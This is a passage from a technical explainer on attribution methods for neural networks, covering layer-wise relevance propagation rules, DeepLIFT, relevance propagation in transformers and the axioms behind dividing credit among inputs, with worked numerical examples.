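| Z-plus | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Four of these rules conserve the output exactly, yet they differ on whether x₂ gets positive, negative or zero relevance. Removing x₂ would raise the output from 5 to 7, so the basic rule's −2 happens to match x₂'s leave-one-out score. The z-plus rule's 2 instead reflects x₂'s two-thirds share of the positive input to h₁ and leaves out its inhibition of h₂. Someone using a z-plus heatmap to predict the effect of removing the highlighted pixels could therefore get even the direction of the change wrong.

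The alpha-beta formula conserves relevance only if every neuron has both positive and negative contributions, a condition that, according to Gibaru and Nyiri, papers on the rule usually leave unstated. Neither y nor h₁ has a negative contribution, so software that drops the missing term would double the relevance they pass on. This would give scores of (12, 4), a total of 16 for an output of 5. The alpha-beta row in the table uses Gibaru and Nyiri's correction, which divides all of such a neuron's relevance among the contributions it has. They also found that z-plus lost a median of 45 per cent of the output in ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image classifier whose hidden activations can be negative. The loss occurred at sums whose contributions were all negative.

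In return, z-plus is much more stable. As h₂ approaches zero in the example, its relevance and all its messages approach zero, so the scores change smoothly. In the noise test on VGG16, the z-plus scores changed by only 0.06 per cent.

### Different rules at different depths

Early users of LRP applied one rule to the whole network. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, describe how practice moved to a composite of several:

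- In the fully connected layers near the output, users apply the epsilon or basic rule, which keeps the evidence against a class as well as the evidence for it.
- In the convolutional layers below, they use alpha-beta, usually with α of 1 or 2, to avoid the noise of the gradient.
- At the input, they use a rule designed for raw data.

The top layers need signed evidence because z-plus maps hardly change with the class being explained. Kohlbrenner and colleagues show that, for a photograph of a cat and a dog, applying the alpha-beta rule in every layer highlights much the same areas for both animals. Gibaru and Nyiri compared the maps for VGG16's two highest-scoring classes on 50 photographs, ignoring signs. The rank correlation was 1.00 to two decimal places with z-plus and 0.76 with the basic rule.

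The input layer needs its own rule because pixels, unlike ReLU activations, can be negative after preprocessing, and because zero is a legitimate pixel value. Under the epsilon rule, an input of zero gets no relevance, which *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) calls an obvious sign of bias. The w² rule avoids this by dividing relevance in proportion to the squared weights, regardless of the input values. The flat rule divides it equally. For pixels with a known range, the zB rule measures each contribution from the least favourable value the pixel could have, so a pixel can receive relevance for being dark.

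Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested the composite on VGG16 and a smaller classifier, using pictures in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. They measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside the box, and found that the composite located objects better than a single rule did. Better localisation is evidence about the networks only if they rely on the objects. The researchers also found that covering the object lowered the class score more than covering the background did, which supports this assumption on average. But if a network recognised a boat partly by the water, an accurate map would still score lower on this test.

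Samek and colleagues suggest first trying α = 1 and β = 0 in every hidden layer of an unfamiliar ReLU network, then comparing other combinations if there is an objective measure of quality for the task. This is sensible for a user with a definite purpose, but once the settings have been tuned on a measure, a good result on that measure is little evidence that the scores are right in any other sense.

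Some parts of a network don't add up weighted inputs, so they need separate rules. A max-pooling neuron outputs the largest of its inputs, and LRP normally assigns all of the neuron's relevance to that input. If the inputs are 1.00 and 1.01, the second gets all the relevance, but a tiny change in the inputs can shift it all to the first. Leave-one-out would give almost no credit to either input, because each can nearly replace the other.

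Layer-wise relevance propagation also needs a rule for dividing credit when a network multiplies two signals. In a long short-term memory network (LSTM), used for text and other sequences, a gate between 0 and 1 multiplies a signal to control how much of it gets through. If the gate is 0.5 and the signal is 4, credit for the product of 2 could go entirely to the signal, or be split between the two equally or in proportion to their values. Samek and colleagues report that giving all the credit to the signal worked best on standard LSTMs. The attention layers of language models also multiply signals together.

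### Deep Taylor decomposition

With so many rules available, users need a reason to prefer one. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) offered a general justification based on the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function from its value and slopes at a nearby point. If the function is zero at the chosen point x̃, called a root point, the approximation has one term for each input:

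f(x) ≈ Σ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the slopes taken at x̃

These terms could serve as scores, but a good root point is hard to find for a whole network. Bach and colleagues warn that a search near the original picture may end at one that people can't distinguish from the original, and in that case the difference between the two would explain nothing.

Deep Taylor decomposition makes a separate Taylor expansion for each neuron. It treats a neuron's relevance as its activation multiplied by a constant, Rⱼ = aⱼcⱼ. An active ReLU neuron is linear, so the expansion is exact, and neuron j passes neuron i a relevance of (aᵢ − ãᵢ) × wᵢⱼ × cⱼ, where ãᵢ is the value of aᵢ at the root point of the expansion.

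In the worked network, h₂ has an activation of 1 and a relevance of 2, so its constant is 2. The activation reaches zero along the line x₂ = 3x₁. Different routes from the input (1, 2) to that line produce different propagation rules.

| Route from (1, 2) | Root point | Relevance passed to x₁ and x₂ | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink both inputs to zero | (0, 0) | 6, −4 | Basic |
| Shrink x₁ at twice the percentage rate of x₂ | (0.5, 1.5) | 3, −1 | Gamma, γ = 1 |
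| Lower x₁ only | (0.67, 2) | 2, 0 | Z-plus |
| Take the shortest route | (0.7, 2.1) | 1.8, 0.2 | w² |

Samek and colleagues see this as the theoretical foundation of LRP. They say the basic rule is noisy because its root point, the origin, is far from the data, and that the gamma rule does better because its root point is closer.

The choice of root point determines how much relevance each input receives, which is a difficulty for the method. The point (1, 3) is also a root of h₂, and it gives x₁ nothing and x₂ the full 2. The point (1.5, 4.5) gives them −3 and 5. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) generalize this objection in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. If the root points stay constant when the input changes slightly, the method reduces to gradient times input. If they may vary with the input, the theory can justify any explanation.

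Treating cⱼ as a constant is another weakness. This is exact at the output, but in lower layers cⱼ also depends on the activations. Samek and colleagues argue that nested sums weaken this dependence, which makes the approximation plausible but doesn't show how large the error is. Deep Taylor decomposition can therefore show what comparison a rule makes at each neuron, but not whether that comparison is the right one.

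### DeepLIFT and differences from a baseline

DeepLIFT, introduced in the 2017 paper *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, explicitly compares the input with a baseline that the user chooses to suit the problem. The method runs the network on both, records how much each neuron's activation changes, and passes the change in output backward. The scores add up to that change rather than to the output itself.

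At each activation function, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule multiplies by the change in the neuron's activation divided by the change in its pre-activation. Basic LRP uses the ratio of activation to pre-activation, so the two methods agree if every pre-activation is zero at the baseline. In the worked network, the pre-activations are all zero at a baseline of (0, 0), so DeepLIFT also gives (7, −2).

A baseline of (0, 1) changes the result. At this baseline, h₁ is 1, h₂ is off because its pre-activation is −1, and y is 1. Moving to the input (1, 2) raises h₁ by 2 and y by 4. The pre-activation of h₂ rises by 2 but its activation rises by only 1, so its multiplier is ½. Each input gets 1 through h₁. x₁ also gets 3 × ½ × 2 = 3 through h₂, and x₂ gets −1 × ½ × 2 = −1. The total scores are (4, 0), which add up to the change of 4 in y.

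DeepLIFT can give credit even where the gradient is zero. In the door network 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), the basic rule gave Ana and Ben no credit. With a baseline where neither pushes, the neuron's activation falls from 1 at the baseline to 0 when both push, and DeepLIFT splits that whole change equally between them.

The Rescale rule can still miss an input whose effect another input cancels. In the earlier shoe example, the number of pairs is the smaller of x₁ left shoes and x₂ right shoes, which can be written as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). With one left shoe, three right shoes and a baseline of none, the ReLU neuron outputs zero for both the baseline and the actual input, so the rule gives all the credit to the left shoe. DeepLIFT's alternative rule, RevealCancel, which *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes alongside Rescale, treats the positive and negative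 changes to a neuron's input separately and averages the effect of adding each one first or second. This gives each kind of shoe half the credit, matching the Shapley values. DeepSHAP reduces the dependence on any single baseline by averaging DeepLIFT scores over many baselines.

### Relevance as a sum over paths

LRP computes its scores layer by layer, but the same scores are also sums over paths through the network. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) build a general account of LRP on this fact in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*. They call a sequence of neurons, one from each layer, a walk. The relevance of a walk is the output's relevance multiplied by the fractions passed on at each step.

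The worked network has four walks:

| Walk | Basic rule | Z-plus |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ → h₁ → y | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ → h₁ → y | 2 | 2 |
| x₁ → h₂ → y | 6 | 2 |
| x₂ → h₂ → y | −4 | 0 |

The scores of the walks that start at x₁ add up to its usual score, and the scores of those that pass through h₂ add up to the relevance of h₂. Xiong and colleagues divide every score by the output, so that the scores of all the walks add up to 1. The scores then follow the sum and product rules of probability, except that they can be negative or greater than 1. For example, the relevance of x₁ given h₂ is 6 ÷ 2 = 3 under the basic rule.

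The number of walks grows very quickly with depth, but passing messages back layer by layer produces the same sums without listing every walk, as it does for chains of probabilities. If the user blocks all but a few chosen neurons on the way, the messages give the relevance of only the walks through those neurons. The user can then measure how much of the output passed through a particular pair of neurons in different layers, which cannot be determined from their separate scores.

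Xiong and colleagues tested such joint scores by removing neurons. For sets A and B in different layers, they took the original output, subtracted the outputs without A and without B, and added the output without both. The result is zero if the effects of A and B simply add up, and positive if the sets act along the same path. This measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the joint relevance of pairs in a small network trained on handwritten digits, and 0.53 for channels in VGG16. The score they derived from occlusion, which removes both sets at once, had correlations of only 0.20 and 0.04, but it measures the total effect of A and B, so it was unlikely to match a measure of their interaction.

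The same test shows a limit when two sets are backups for each other. Removing either one alone doesn't change the output, but removing both lowers it, so the result is negative. Under z-plus, the walks for a positive output never have negative relevance, so no sum of them could match the negative result.

### A rule as the choice of a reference

Gibaru and Nyiri describe LRP as a problem in optimal transport, the branch of mathematics that studies the best way to move a quantity from one arrangement to another. They treat relevance as a flow along the network's connections. The flow into each hidden neuron must equal the flow out, as with current in an electrical circuit. Many flows satisfy this condition, so the user also supplies a reference, a set of numbers from the forward pass that indicates how each neuron should divide its relevance.

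The solution is the conserving flow closest to the reference in relative entropy, a measure of the difference between two sets of proportions. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that there is exactly one such flow and that its distance from the reference is zero, which means each neuron can match the reference proportions exactly. Using the signed contributions as the reference gives the basic rule, using only the positive contributions gives z-plus, and using a weighted mixture of positive and negative contributions gives alpha-beta.

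This puts the familiar rules in a single framework that also covers networks with skip connections. It gives no independent reason to prefer one rule, because a perfect match exists for any reference. Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that their theorem neither selects a reference nor guarantees that the scores are faithful. The choice of reference is therefore as free as the choice of root point in deep Taylor decomposition.

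The framework gives a new method when it compares the amounts on every connection instead of the proportions at each neuron. This method is called Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation, after the algorithm that computes it. Suppose one input contributes 1 to each of two hidden neurons, and these contribute 4 and 1 to an output of 5. LRP sends 4 through the first neuron because it uses only the contributions at the last step. The Sinkhorn method balances both steps and sends 3⅓.

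Unlike z-plus, the Sinkhorn method can divide relevance differently when a neuron is rescaled without changing the network's function. If we multiply the first neuron's activation by 9 and divide its outgoing weight by 9, z-plus still sends 4 units of relevance through that neuron, but the Sinkhorn method now sends about 4.3. On VGG16, the Sinkhorn method took 22 seconds per picture, compared with 0.16 seconds for z-plus, and its maps mostly followed edges and textures.

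## Relevance propagation in transformers

The LRP rules described so far divide credit among the terms of sums whose weights are fixed after training. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also compute sums whose weights depend on the input. A propagation rule for transformers must therefore specify how much credit these weights get.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. These vectors pass through a stack of blocks. Each block adds its results to the vector at each position instead of replacing it, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. At the end, a language model converts the vector at the last position into a logit for every token that could come next.

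Part of each block is a feed-forward network of ordinary neurons, which processes each position separately. The other part is attention, which moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads, and each head uses learned matrices to compute a query, a key and a value for every token. To update one token, the head compares that token's query q with the key kᵢ of each token i, turns the results into weights, and averages the values vᵢ:

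sᵢ = q · kᵢ / √d

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

o = Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ

Here sᵢ is an attention score, d is the length of the key vectors, pᵢ is an attention weight and o is the head's output. The middle step, the softmax, makes the weights positive and add up to 1. In most language models, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens.

Each block also contains layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a stable range. It subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. A common variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction.

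### Where the basic rule fails

An attention head multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, and both factors in each product depend on the input. Gradient times input, which matches the basic LRP rule in ReLU networks, credits each factor with the whole product. For 3 × 4 = 12, it gives 12 to the 3 and 12 to the 4, for a total of 24.

The softmax adds another difficulty because its output isn't zero when its inputs are. If every score is zero, each of N tokens still gets a weight of 1/N, which can't be attributed to any score. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake et al., 2022) shows that gradient times input generally doesn't conserve relevance in an attention head. The error depends on the covariance between the attention scores and the vectors the head averages, so some heads can get too much credit and others too little.

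Layer normalisation causes the most severe loss. Doubling every entry of a vector leaves the normalised result almost unchanged, so moving all the entries towards zero together has almost no effect until they get very close to it. The gradient times input scores therefore nearly cancel out. Ali and colleagues derive the exact relation:

total relevance before normalisation = ε / (variance + ε) × total relevance after it

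The constant ε prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and a typical ε of 0.000001, only about a millionth of the relevance gets through.

### CP-LRP and AttnLRP

Ali and colleagues solve both problems by treating the attention weights and the normalisation's scaling factor as constants during the backward pass. Their method is now usually called CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. With the weights fixed, attention is an ordinary weighted sum, and the basic rule divides the output's relevance Rₒ among the values:

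relevance of vᵢ = (pᵢvᵢ / o) × Rₒ

The calculation applies to each entry of the vectors separately. Queries and keys get no credit. This follows the practice that worked best for LSTM gates, which gives all the credit to the signal and none to the gate. It is also easy to program, since the user marks the weights and scaling factors as constants and runs gradient times input as usual.

The drawback is that CP-LRP gives tokens no credit for directing attention. For example, if a prompt asks for the second name in a list, the word "second" may affect the answer mainly by making a head attend to the right name.

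Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, credit the attention weights as well. When two numbers are multiplied, their method gives half the relevance to each, which is also the Shapley division with a baseline of zero:

relevance of vᵢ = relevance of pᵢ = ½ × (pᵢvᵢ / o) × Rₒ

If the values have several entries, the relevance of pᵢ is the sum over all of them. The method then passes this relevance through the softmax by replacing the softmax with its linear approximation at the actual scores:

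relevance of sᵢ = sᵢ × (relevance of pᵢ − pᵢ × total relevance of all the weights)

Finally, it divides the relevance of each score equally between the query and the key. The scores' total relevance usually differs from that of the weights. Achtibat and colleagues assign the difference to a hidden bias, because the softmax produces equal weights even when all the scores are zero. They argue that assigning all of the weights' relevance to the scores can make the calculation unstable.

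AttnLRP also holds the scaling factor in layer normalisation constant, and Achtibat and colleagues show that this follows from a Taylor expansion around zero. A component can shrink the other components' contributions after normalisation by making the residual stream larger, but it gets no credit for this indirect effect when the scaling factor is held constant.

Relevance scores also depend on how a method handles the feed-forward layers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations of CP-LRP applied LRP rules only in the attention blocks. Elsewhere they used the plain gradient, which can reverse the sign of relevance at GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers. At an input of −1, GELU outputs about −0.16 and its slope is about −0.08, so gradient times input turns a relevance of 1 into about −0.5.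 Implementations now usually pass relevance through an activation function unchanged, so two programs labeled CP-LRP may produce different scores.

### Two tokens worked by hand

Suppose a head updates the second of two tokens, and every vector has one entry. The second token's query is 1. The keys of the two tokens are 1.1 and 0, and their values are 4 and 8. The attention scores are then 1.1 and 0, the weights are ¾ and ¼, and the output is ¾ × 4 + ¼ × 8 = 5. Let the output's relevance also be 5.

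CP-LRP gives 3 to the first token's value and 2 to the second's. AttnLRP splits each amount equally between the value and its attention weight, so the first token's value and weight get 1.5 each, and the second's get 1 each. The relevance of the first score is then 1.1 × (1.5 − ¾ × 2.5) = −0.41, which the query and the first key share equally. The second score is zero, so it gets no relevance.

| Rule | First value | Second value | Query | First key | Second key | Total |
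|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3 | 2 | −0.82 | −0.82 | 0 | 3.35 |
| CP-LRP | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 1 | −0.21 | −0.21 | 0 | 2.09 |

AttnLRP assigns the other 2.91 to the hidden bias. Its negative scores make sense, because more attention to the first token would pull the output down towards that token's value of 4. CP-LRP leaves out this effect. But neither rule's scores match the effect of removing the first token. The second token would then get all the attention and the output would rise from 5 to 8, yet the first token's value and key together get a positive score, 3 under CP-LRP and 1.29 under AttnLRP.

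If both tokens have a value of 4, they are redundant. The output is 4 however the head divides its attention, and hiding either token doesn't change it. CP-LRP still gives them 3 and 1. AttnLRP gives their values 1.5 and 0.5, gives the queries and keys nothing, and leaves 2 with the hidden bias. Both rules divide credit between the tokens in proportion to their attention weights, even though the weights don't affect the output here.

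The relevances AttnLRP assigns also depend on the scores' zero point. Adding 1 to both scores leaves every attention weight the same but changes the scores' relevances from −0.41 and 0 to −0.79 and 0.38.

The equal split of products has a similar weakness. If a network computes q × k × v by multiplying q and k first, v gets half the relevance and q and k get a quarter each. If it multiplies k and v first, q gets half. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that AttnLRP's rule for products violates implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function get the same explanation. The paper confirms this in linear attention, a variant without the softmax, and finds that skipping the softmax when propagating relevance, as CP-LRP does, brings the scores closer to leave-one-out.

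CP-LRP is simpler and conserves the output, but it can't credit a token for directing attention. AttnLRP can, but it has a hidden bias and requires some arbitrary choices about how to divide a product. *Playing the network backward* (Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to compare such rules by describing backward attribution as a two-player game on the network's graph. Gradients and the alpha-beta rules correspond to different equilibria of this game.

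### Credit for position

Attention alone does not encode word order, so a transformer needs a positional encoding to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Some models add a position vector to each token's vector before the first layer. Many recent ones, including the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, use rotary encoding instead. It rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so attention scores reflect how far apart two tokens are.

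Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier LRP methods for transformers ignored position. Their method, Positional-Aware LRP (PA-LRP), treats each input as a pair made up of a token and its position. When the model adds a position vector P to a token vector E, the basic rule divides the relevance of the sum between them:

relevance of P = P / (P + E + ε) × relevance of the sum

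If an entry of the token vector is 3, the matching entry of the position vector is 1, and their sum has a relevance of 4, the token gets a relevance of 3 and the position gets 1. A method that reports only the token's share omits a quarter of the relevance.

For rotary encoding, the method starts from the relevance that AttnLRP assigns to the rotated queries and keys, and in each layer it assigns half of each to the rotation. CP-LRP can't be extended this way because it assigns no relevance to queries or keys.

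Bakish and colleagues prove that these rules conserve relevance. But to get one score per token, they add up the token's relevance and its position's relevance from every layer, keeping only the positive entries. The final scores therefore no longer add up to the output, and they omit evidence against the answer. Bakish and colleagues report better results than AttnLRP on removal tests, but anyone who needs signed scores would have to skip this last step.

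### Rules for operations instead of architectures

Software for LRP usually attaches its rules to whole components, such as an attention layer, so each new architecture needs new code. Lee, Smith-Halverson and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, avoid this with DynamicLRP, which attaches rules to basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Deep-learning software already records these operations in a graph to compute gradients. DynamicLRP follows this graph from the output back to the inputs, using rules for 47 types of operation. It could handle 99.99 per cent of the 31,465 operations in 15 architectures.

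The main technical obstacle is missing data. For a sum c = a + b, both slopes are 1, so the software discards a and b to save memory, but LRP needs their values to divide the relevance of c between them. When values are missing, DynamicLRP sets up a placeholder, which Lee and colleagues call a promise, and continues along the graph until it reaches an operation whose result is still in memory. It recomputes the missing values from there and then carries out the postponed steps.

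The coverage figure shows that a rule exists for almost every operation, but not that the rule divides credit well. DynamicLRP divides a sum in proportion to the absolute sizes of its terms:

relevance of a = |a| / (|a| + |b|) × relevance of c

This rule gives positive credit to a term that lowers the sum, as does the rule that Bach and colleagues used as a counterexample. It prevents very large scores when the terms nearly cancel. But the residual stream consists of such sums, so in a transformer the choice of rule affects the scores at every block.

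### Bounds on relevance and the choice of gamma

Achtibat and colleagues found visible noise in the relevance maps of vision transformers, which process patches of an image as tokens, but not in those of language models. They therefore used the gamma rule, which strengthens positive contributions, only for vision. In *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2026) study how large relevance scores can become under the gamma and alpha-beta rules, and how to choose the gamma rule's parameter γ. Their proofs cover ordinary weighted sums, so they apply to a transformer's linear layers but not to its attention products or softmax.

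For the alpha-beta rule, they write α as 1 + β, with β zero or positive. If the output starts with a relevance of 1, then t layers further back the positive scores add up to at most

2ᵗ⁻¹ × (1 + β)ᵗ

When β is zero (the z-plus rule), the limit is 1. Binder and colleagues' limit doesn't depend on the weights, unlike the matching limit for the gradient, which grows with the size of the weights in every layer. Their limit can be very loose, though. With β = 1, the positive scores ten layers back could in theory add up to 524,288.

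The gamma rule needs an extra condition to keep scores bounded, because its denominator can come close to zero. Suppose a neuron receives contributions of 3 and −5. With γ = 0.6, the positive contribution grows to 4.8 and the sum is −0.2, so the neuron's relevance is multiplied by −24 for the first input and by 25 for the second. With γ = 4, the contributions are 15 and −5, and the multipliers are 1.5 and −0.5. Binder and colleagues prove that the scores are bounded if √γ is greater than the ratio of negative to positive contributions at every neuron that has any positive ones. In this example the ratio is 5/3, so γ must be above about 2.8.

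A suitable γ can be surprisingly large. Binder and colleagues describe 10 as too low and 1,000 as appropriate for the vision transformer SwinV2-Tiny on a picture of a tricycle. They also developed a version called lifted gamma, which adjusts the setting automatically.

To test how stable the scores were, they averaged the maps for 25 noisy copies of a picture, did the same for another 25 copies, and measured the gap between the two averages after scaling them to the same length. On SwinV2-Tiny, the typical gap was about five times the gradient's with γ = 100, and about half the gradient's with lifted gamma at the same nominal setting. The automatic adjustment makes the scores more repeatable, although the test doesn't measure whether they are correct.

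### Explaining real failures of language models

Most research on attribution in language models uses short, artificial prompts. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tested whether AttnLRP could explain mistakes on ordinary benchmarks. For each mistake, they found the first wrong token in the model's answer and a token that would have put the answer back on track. They then explained the difference between the two logits:

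target = logit of the wrong token − logit of the right token

A positive score means an input token pushed the model towards the mistake, and a negative score means it pushed towards the right answer. Taking the difference between the two logits removes whatever raises both equally, such as evidence that the next word should be a noun.

Most of the failures came from Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 0.6 billion parameters. The rest came from the 4-billion-parameter version, which Tan and colleagues used for GAIA2, a test of AI agents whose inputs average about 12,000 tokens.

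| Benchmark | Task | Failures collected | Share with a usable pair of tokens | Result of the attribution analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | Input scores explained most cases |
| GAIA2 | Agent tasks | 300 | 17.0% | Input scores explained most cases |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% | Input scores explained most cases |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | Many cases remained unexplained |

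Several language models proposed the first wrong token, and people checked the proposals. A pair of wrong and right tokens was usable only if substituting the right token led to a correct answer and the wrong token's logit was higher by more than 1. These conditions make the comparisons clean but exclude about four-fifths of the 926 failures. On three benchmarks, the method explained most of the cases it could be applied to, but those are a small share of all the mistakes.

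In the most common pattern, the model gave too little weight to a relevant token. One prompt was for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas. Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma anyway, and the word "commas" in the instruction had no negative score. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the same word counted clearly against writing a comma. In other cases, the model gave too much weight to an irrelevant token, particularly in the coding and agent tasks.

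When the input scores did not explain the model's output, Tan and colleagues built an attribution graph, which traces relevance between tokens from layer to layer. In one case, the model should have started its answer with a pair of angle brackets but wrote "First", a word from the prompt. The graph showed strong support for the brackets at layer 16, but contributions from "First" in later layers outweighed it.

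Even these graphs left many of the mathematical errors unexplained. In one error, the model had to continue a calculation of 1.0175²⁰, which is about 1.41, and wrote 0 instead of 1 after "1.4". Tan and colleagues suggest that explaining such errors requires tracing individual neurons, because their graphs combine all the entries of each token's vector into one number.

People judged whether an attribution "explained" a failure by reading the scores, and two of the researchers checked each finding. A plausible pattern isn't necessarily the cause of the mistake. Some more direct evidence comes from hiding the highest-scoring tokens. Hiding about two of them, on average, was enough to make the model stop preferring the wrong token, which suggests that high scores often mark tokens the mistake depends on. This test is less informative about underweighted instructions, because their tokens have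 low scores and hiding them wouldn't show what would happen if the model gave them more weight.

The heatmaps also leave out special tokens, such as the one that marks the beginning of the text. These tokens often get very high relevance because attention heads tend to direct spare attention to them, a pattern known as the attention sink. Leaving them out makes the rest of the map readable, but the visible scores can then omit a large part of the total relevance.

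Tan and colleagues also ran larger Qwen3 models on cases the smallest one got wrong. The average scores of the instruction, the question and the partial answer all became negative when a larger model corrected the mistake, but hardly changed when it didn't. The researchers take this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. Part of the shift is expected, though, because the scores divide up the logit difference, which is negative when a model prefers the right token. The change in the instruction tokens is more informative, since they had not counted against the mistake in the smallest model but clearly did in the larger ones.

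## What proofs show about redundancy and credit

Every policy so far requires some choice, such as a baseline, a root point or a way to divide a product. Researchers have tried to narrow these choices with axioms, which are properties that any fair division of credit should have. Proofs can show which axioms are compatible and which scores follow from them. The example of Ana and Ben holding a door shut is enough to show how redundancy matters in these proofs.

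### Two networks that compute the same function

Recall the two networks that represent the door:

A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

B = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

When neither input is negative, both networks output the smaller of 1 and x₁ + x₂. They can differ on negative inputs, but passing each input through its own ReLU first removes that difference and leaves the scores below unchanged. The table gives the scores when Ana and Ben are both pushing, so both inputs and the output are 1. The baseline is zero for every policy that uses one.

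| Policy | Each input's score in A | Each input's score in B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Basic LRP, with biases taking their share | 0 (a bias gets 1) | 0 (a bias gets 1) |
| Z-plus | 0.5 | 0 (a bias gets 1) |
| Fall in output when both inputs go | 1 | 1 |

In A, the first neuron has an activation of 2 and the second an activation of 1, so the basic rule gives them relevances of 2 and −1. The first passes 1 to each input, while the second passes −1 to each input and 1 to its bias, so each input's total is 0. The z-plus rule skips the second neuron because it lowers the output, so each input receives half of the relevance. In B, the constant receives all the relevance under either rule.

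The gradient, leave-one-out and the basic rule all give both inputs a score of zero, yet the door opens if Ana and Ben both let go. So a score of zero doesn't show that an input has no role. Simplifying the model by deleting every input with a zero score would remove the whole output.

The z-plus row shows a separate problem, because the scores depend on how the function is written. This breaks implementation invariance, which requires the same scores for both networks. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed the axiom and gave another pair of networks to show that LRP and DeepLIFT break it:

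f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The inner expressions of f and g differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both outputs are zero, so the two networks compute the same function. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both output 1. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks. DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g, and LRP gives the same results if it spreads each bias's share over the inputs. If that share is left with the bias, basic LRP gives (3, −1) for both, because it then equals gradient times input, which depends only on the function. Whether LRP breaks the axiom therefore depends on the rule and on how it treats biases. AttnLRP's rule for products also breaks the axiom, as You and colleagues proved.

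Sundararajan and colleagues argue that training could settle on either version of a network for accidental reasons, so the explanation shouldn't depend on which one it was. This is persuasive when the scores serve as reasons for a decision, because two lenders whose models agree on every applicant should not have to give applicants different reasons. It is less persuasive for an engineer who plans to edit the network and needs to know that in B the inputs act by switching a neuron off.

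The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any input that the function doesn't depend on. Methods that use only the function's output usually satisfy it, but z-plus does not. In the network ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₃) − ReLU(x₃), the last two terms always cancel, so x₃ never affects the output. With both inputs at 1, z-plus counts only the two positive terms and gives x₁ and x₃ half the credit each, while the basic rule gives x₃ a score of 1 − 1 = 0. Trained networks are unlikely to contain an exact cancellation, but a partial one would also inflate the score.

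### Why copies dilute credit

Any method that satisfies the completeness and symmetry axioms must split the credit equally between Ana and Ben, not just Integrated Gradients or Shapley values. Completeness requires the scores to add up to 1, the change in output. Symmetry requires equal scores for two inputs if swapping them never changes the output and they have the same value and the same baseline. Ana and Ben therefore get 1/2 each, and n interchangeable copies would get 1/n each.

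A theorem from economics, which Sundararajan and colleagues apply to neural networks, shows that only path methods and averages of them satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, the dummy axiom and a further axiom, linearity. Linearity requires the scores for a weighted sum of two functions to be the same weighted sum of their separate scores. A path method moves the inputs from the baseline to their actual values along some route and adds up each input's effect on the way. Integrated Gradients uses a straight route, and Shapley values average over routes that change one input at a time.

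Integrated Gradients is also the only single-route method that satisfies symmetry. On any other route, one input gets ahead of another at some point. One can then build a function that treats the two inputs alike and responds only during that stretch, by multiplying them together. The method gives the two inputs unequal credit for this function.

Equal sharing can push an important group down a ranking. Suppose the output is

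min(1, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + 0.3x₅

with every input at 1. The first four inputs are copies that do the same job, and together they are worth 1.0. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give each copy 0.25 and give x₅ 0.3, so x₅ ranks first. Removing x₅ lowers the output from 1.3 to 1.0, but removing all four copies lowers it to 0.3. With ten copies, each would get 0.1, and a report that listed only scores above 0.2 would leave out the whole group. Leave-one-out gives the copies nothing at all.

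The natural solution is to score groups rather than individual features. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* gives the example of a bicycle, which is still recognisable after any one pixel is removed but much harder to recognise without a wheel. If we add up the scores of the four copies, the group gets 1.0 and ranks first. With LRP, we can also score groups of neurons, using the path sums of Xiong and colleagues.

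Grouping also improves predictions about removal. Suppose n copies keep the output at 1 until the last one is removed, when it falls to 0, and we predict the drop from removing several copies by adding up their scores. If each copy has a score of s, removing all but one doesn't lower the output, but the predicted drop is (n − 1)s. Removing all of them lowers the output by 1, but the predicted drop is ns. Setting s = 1/(2n − 1) minimizes the largest error, which is then (n − 1)/(2n − 1). That is a third of the output for two copies and three-sevenths for four, and it approaches a half as the number of copies grows. Unequal scores can't reduce it. A single score of 1 for the group, counted only when every copy is removed, predicts the drop exactly.

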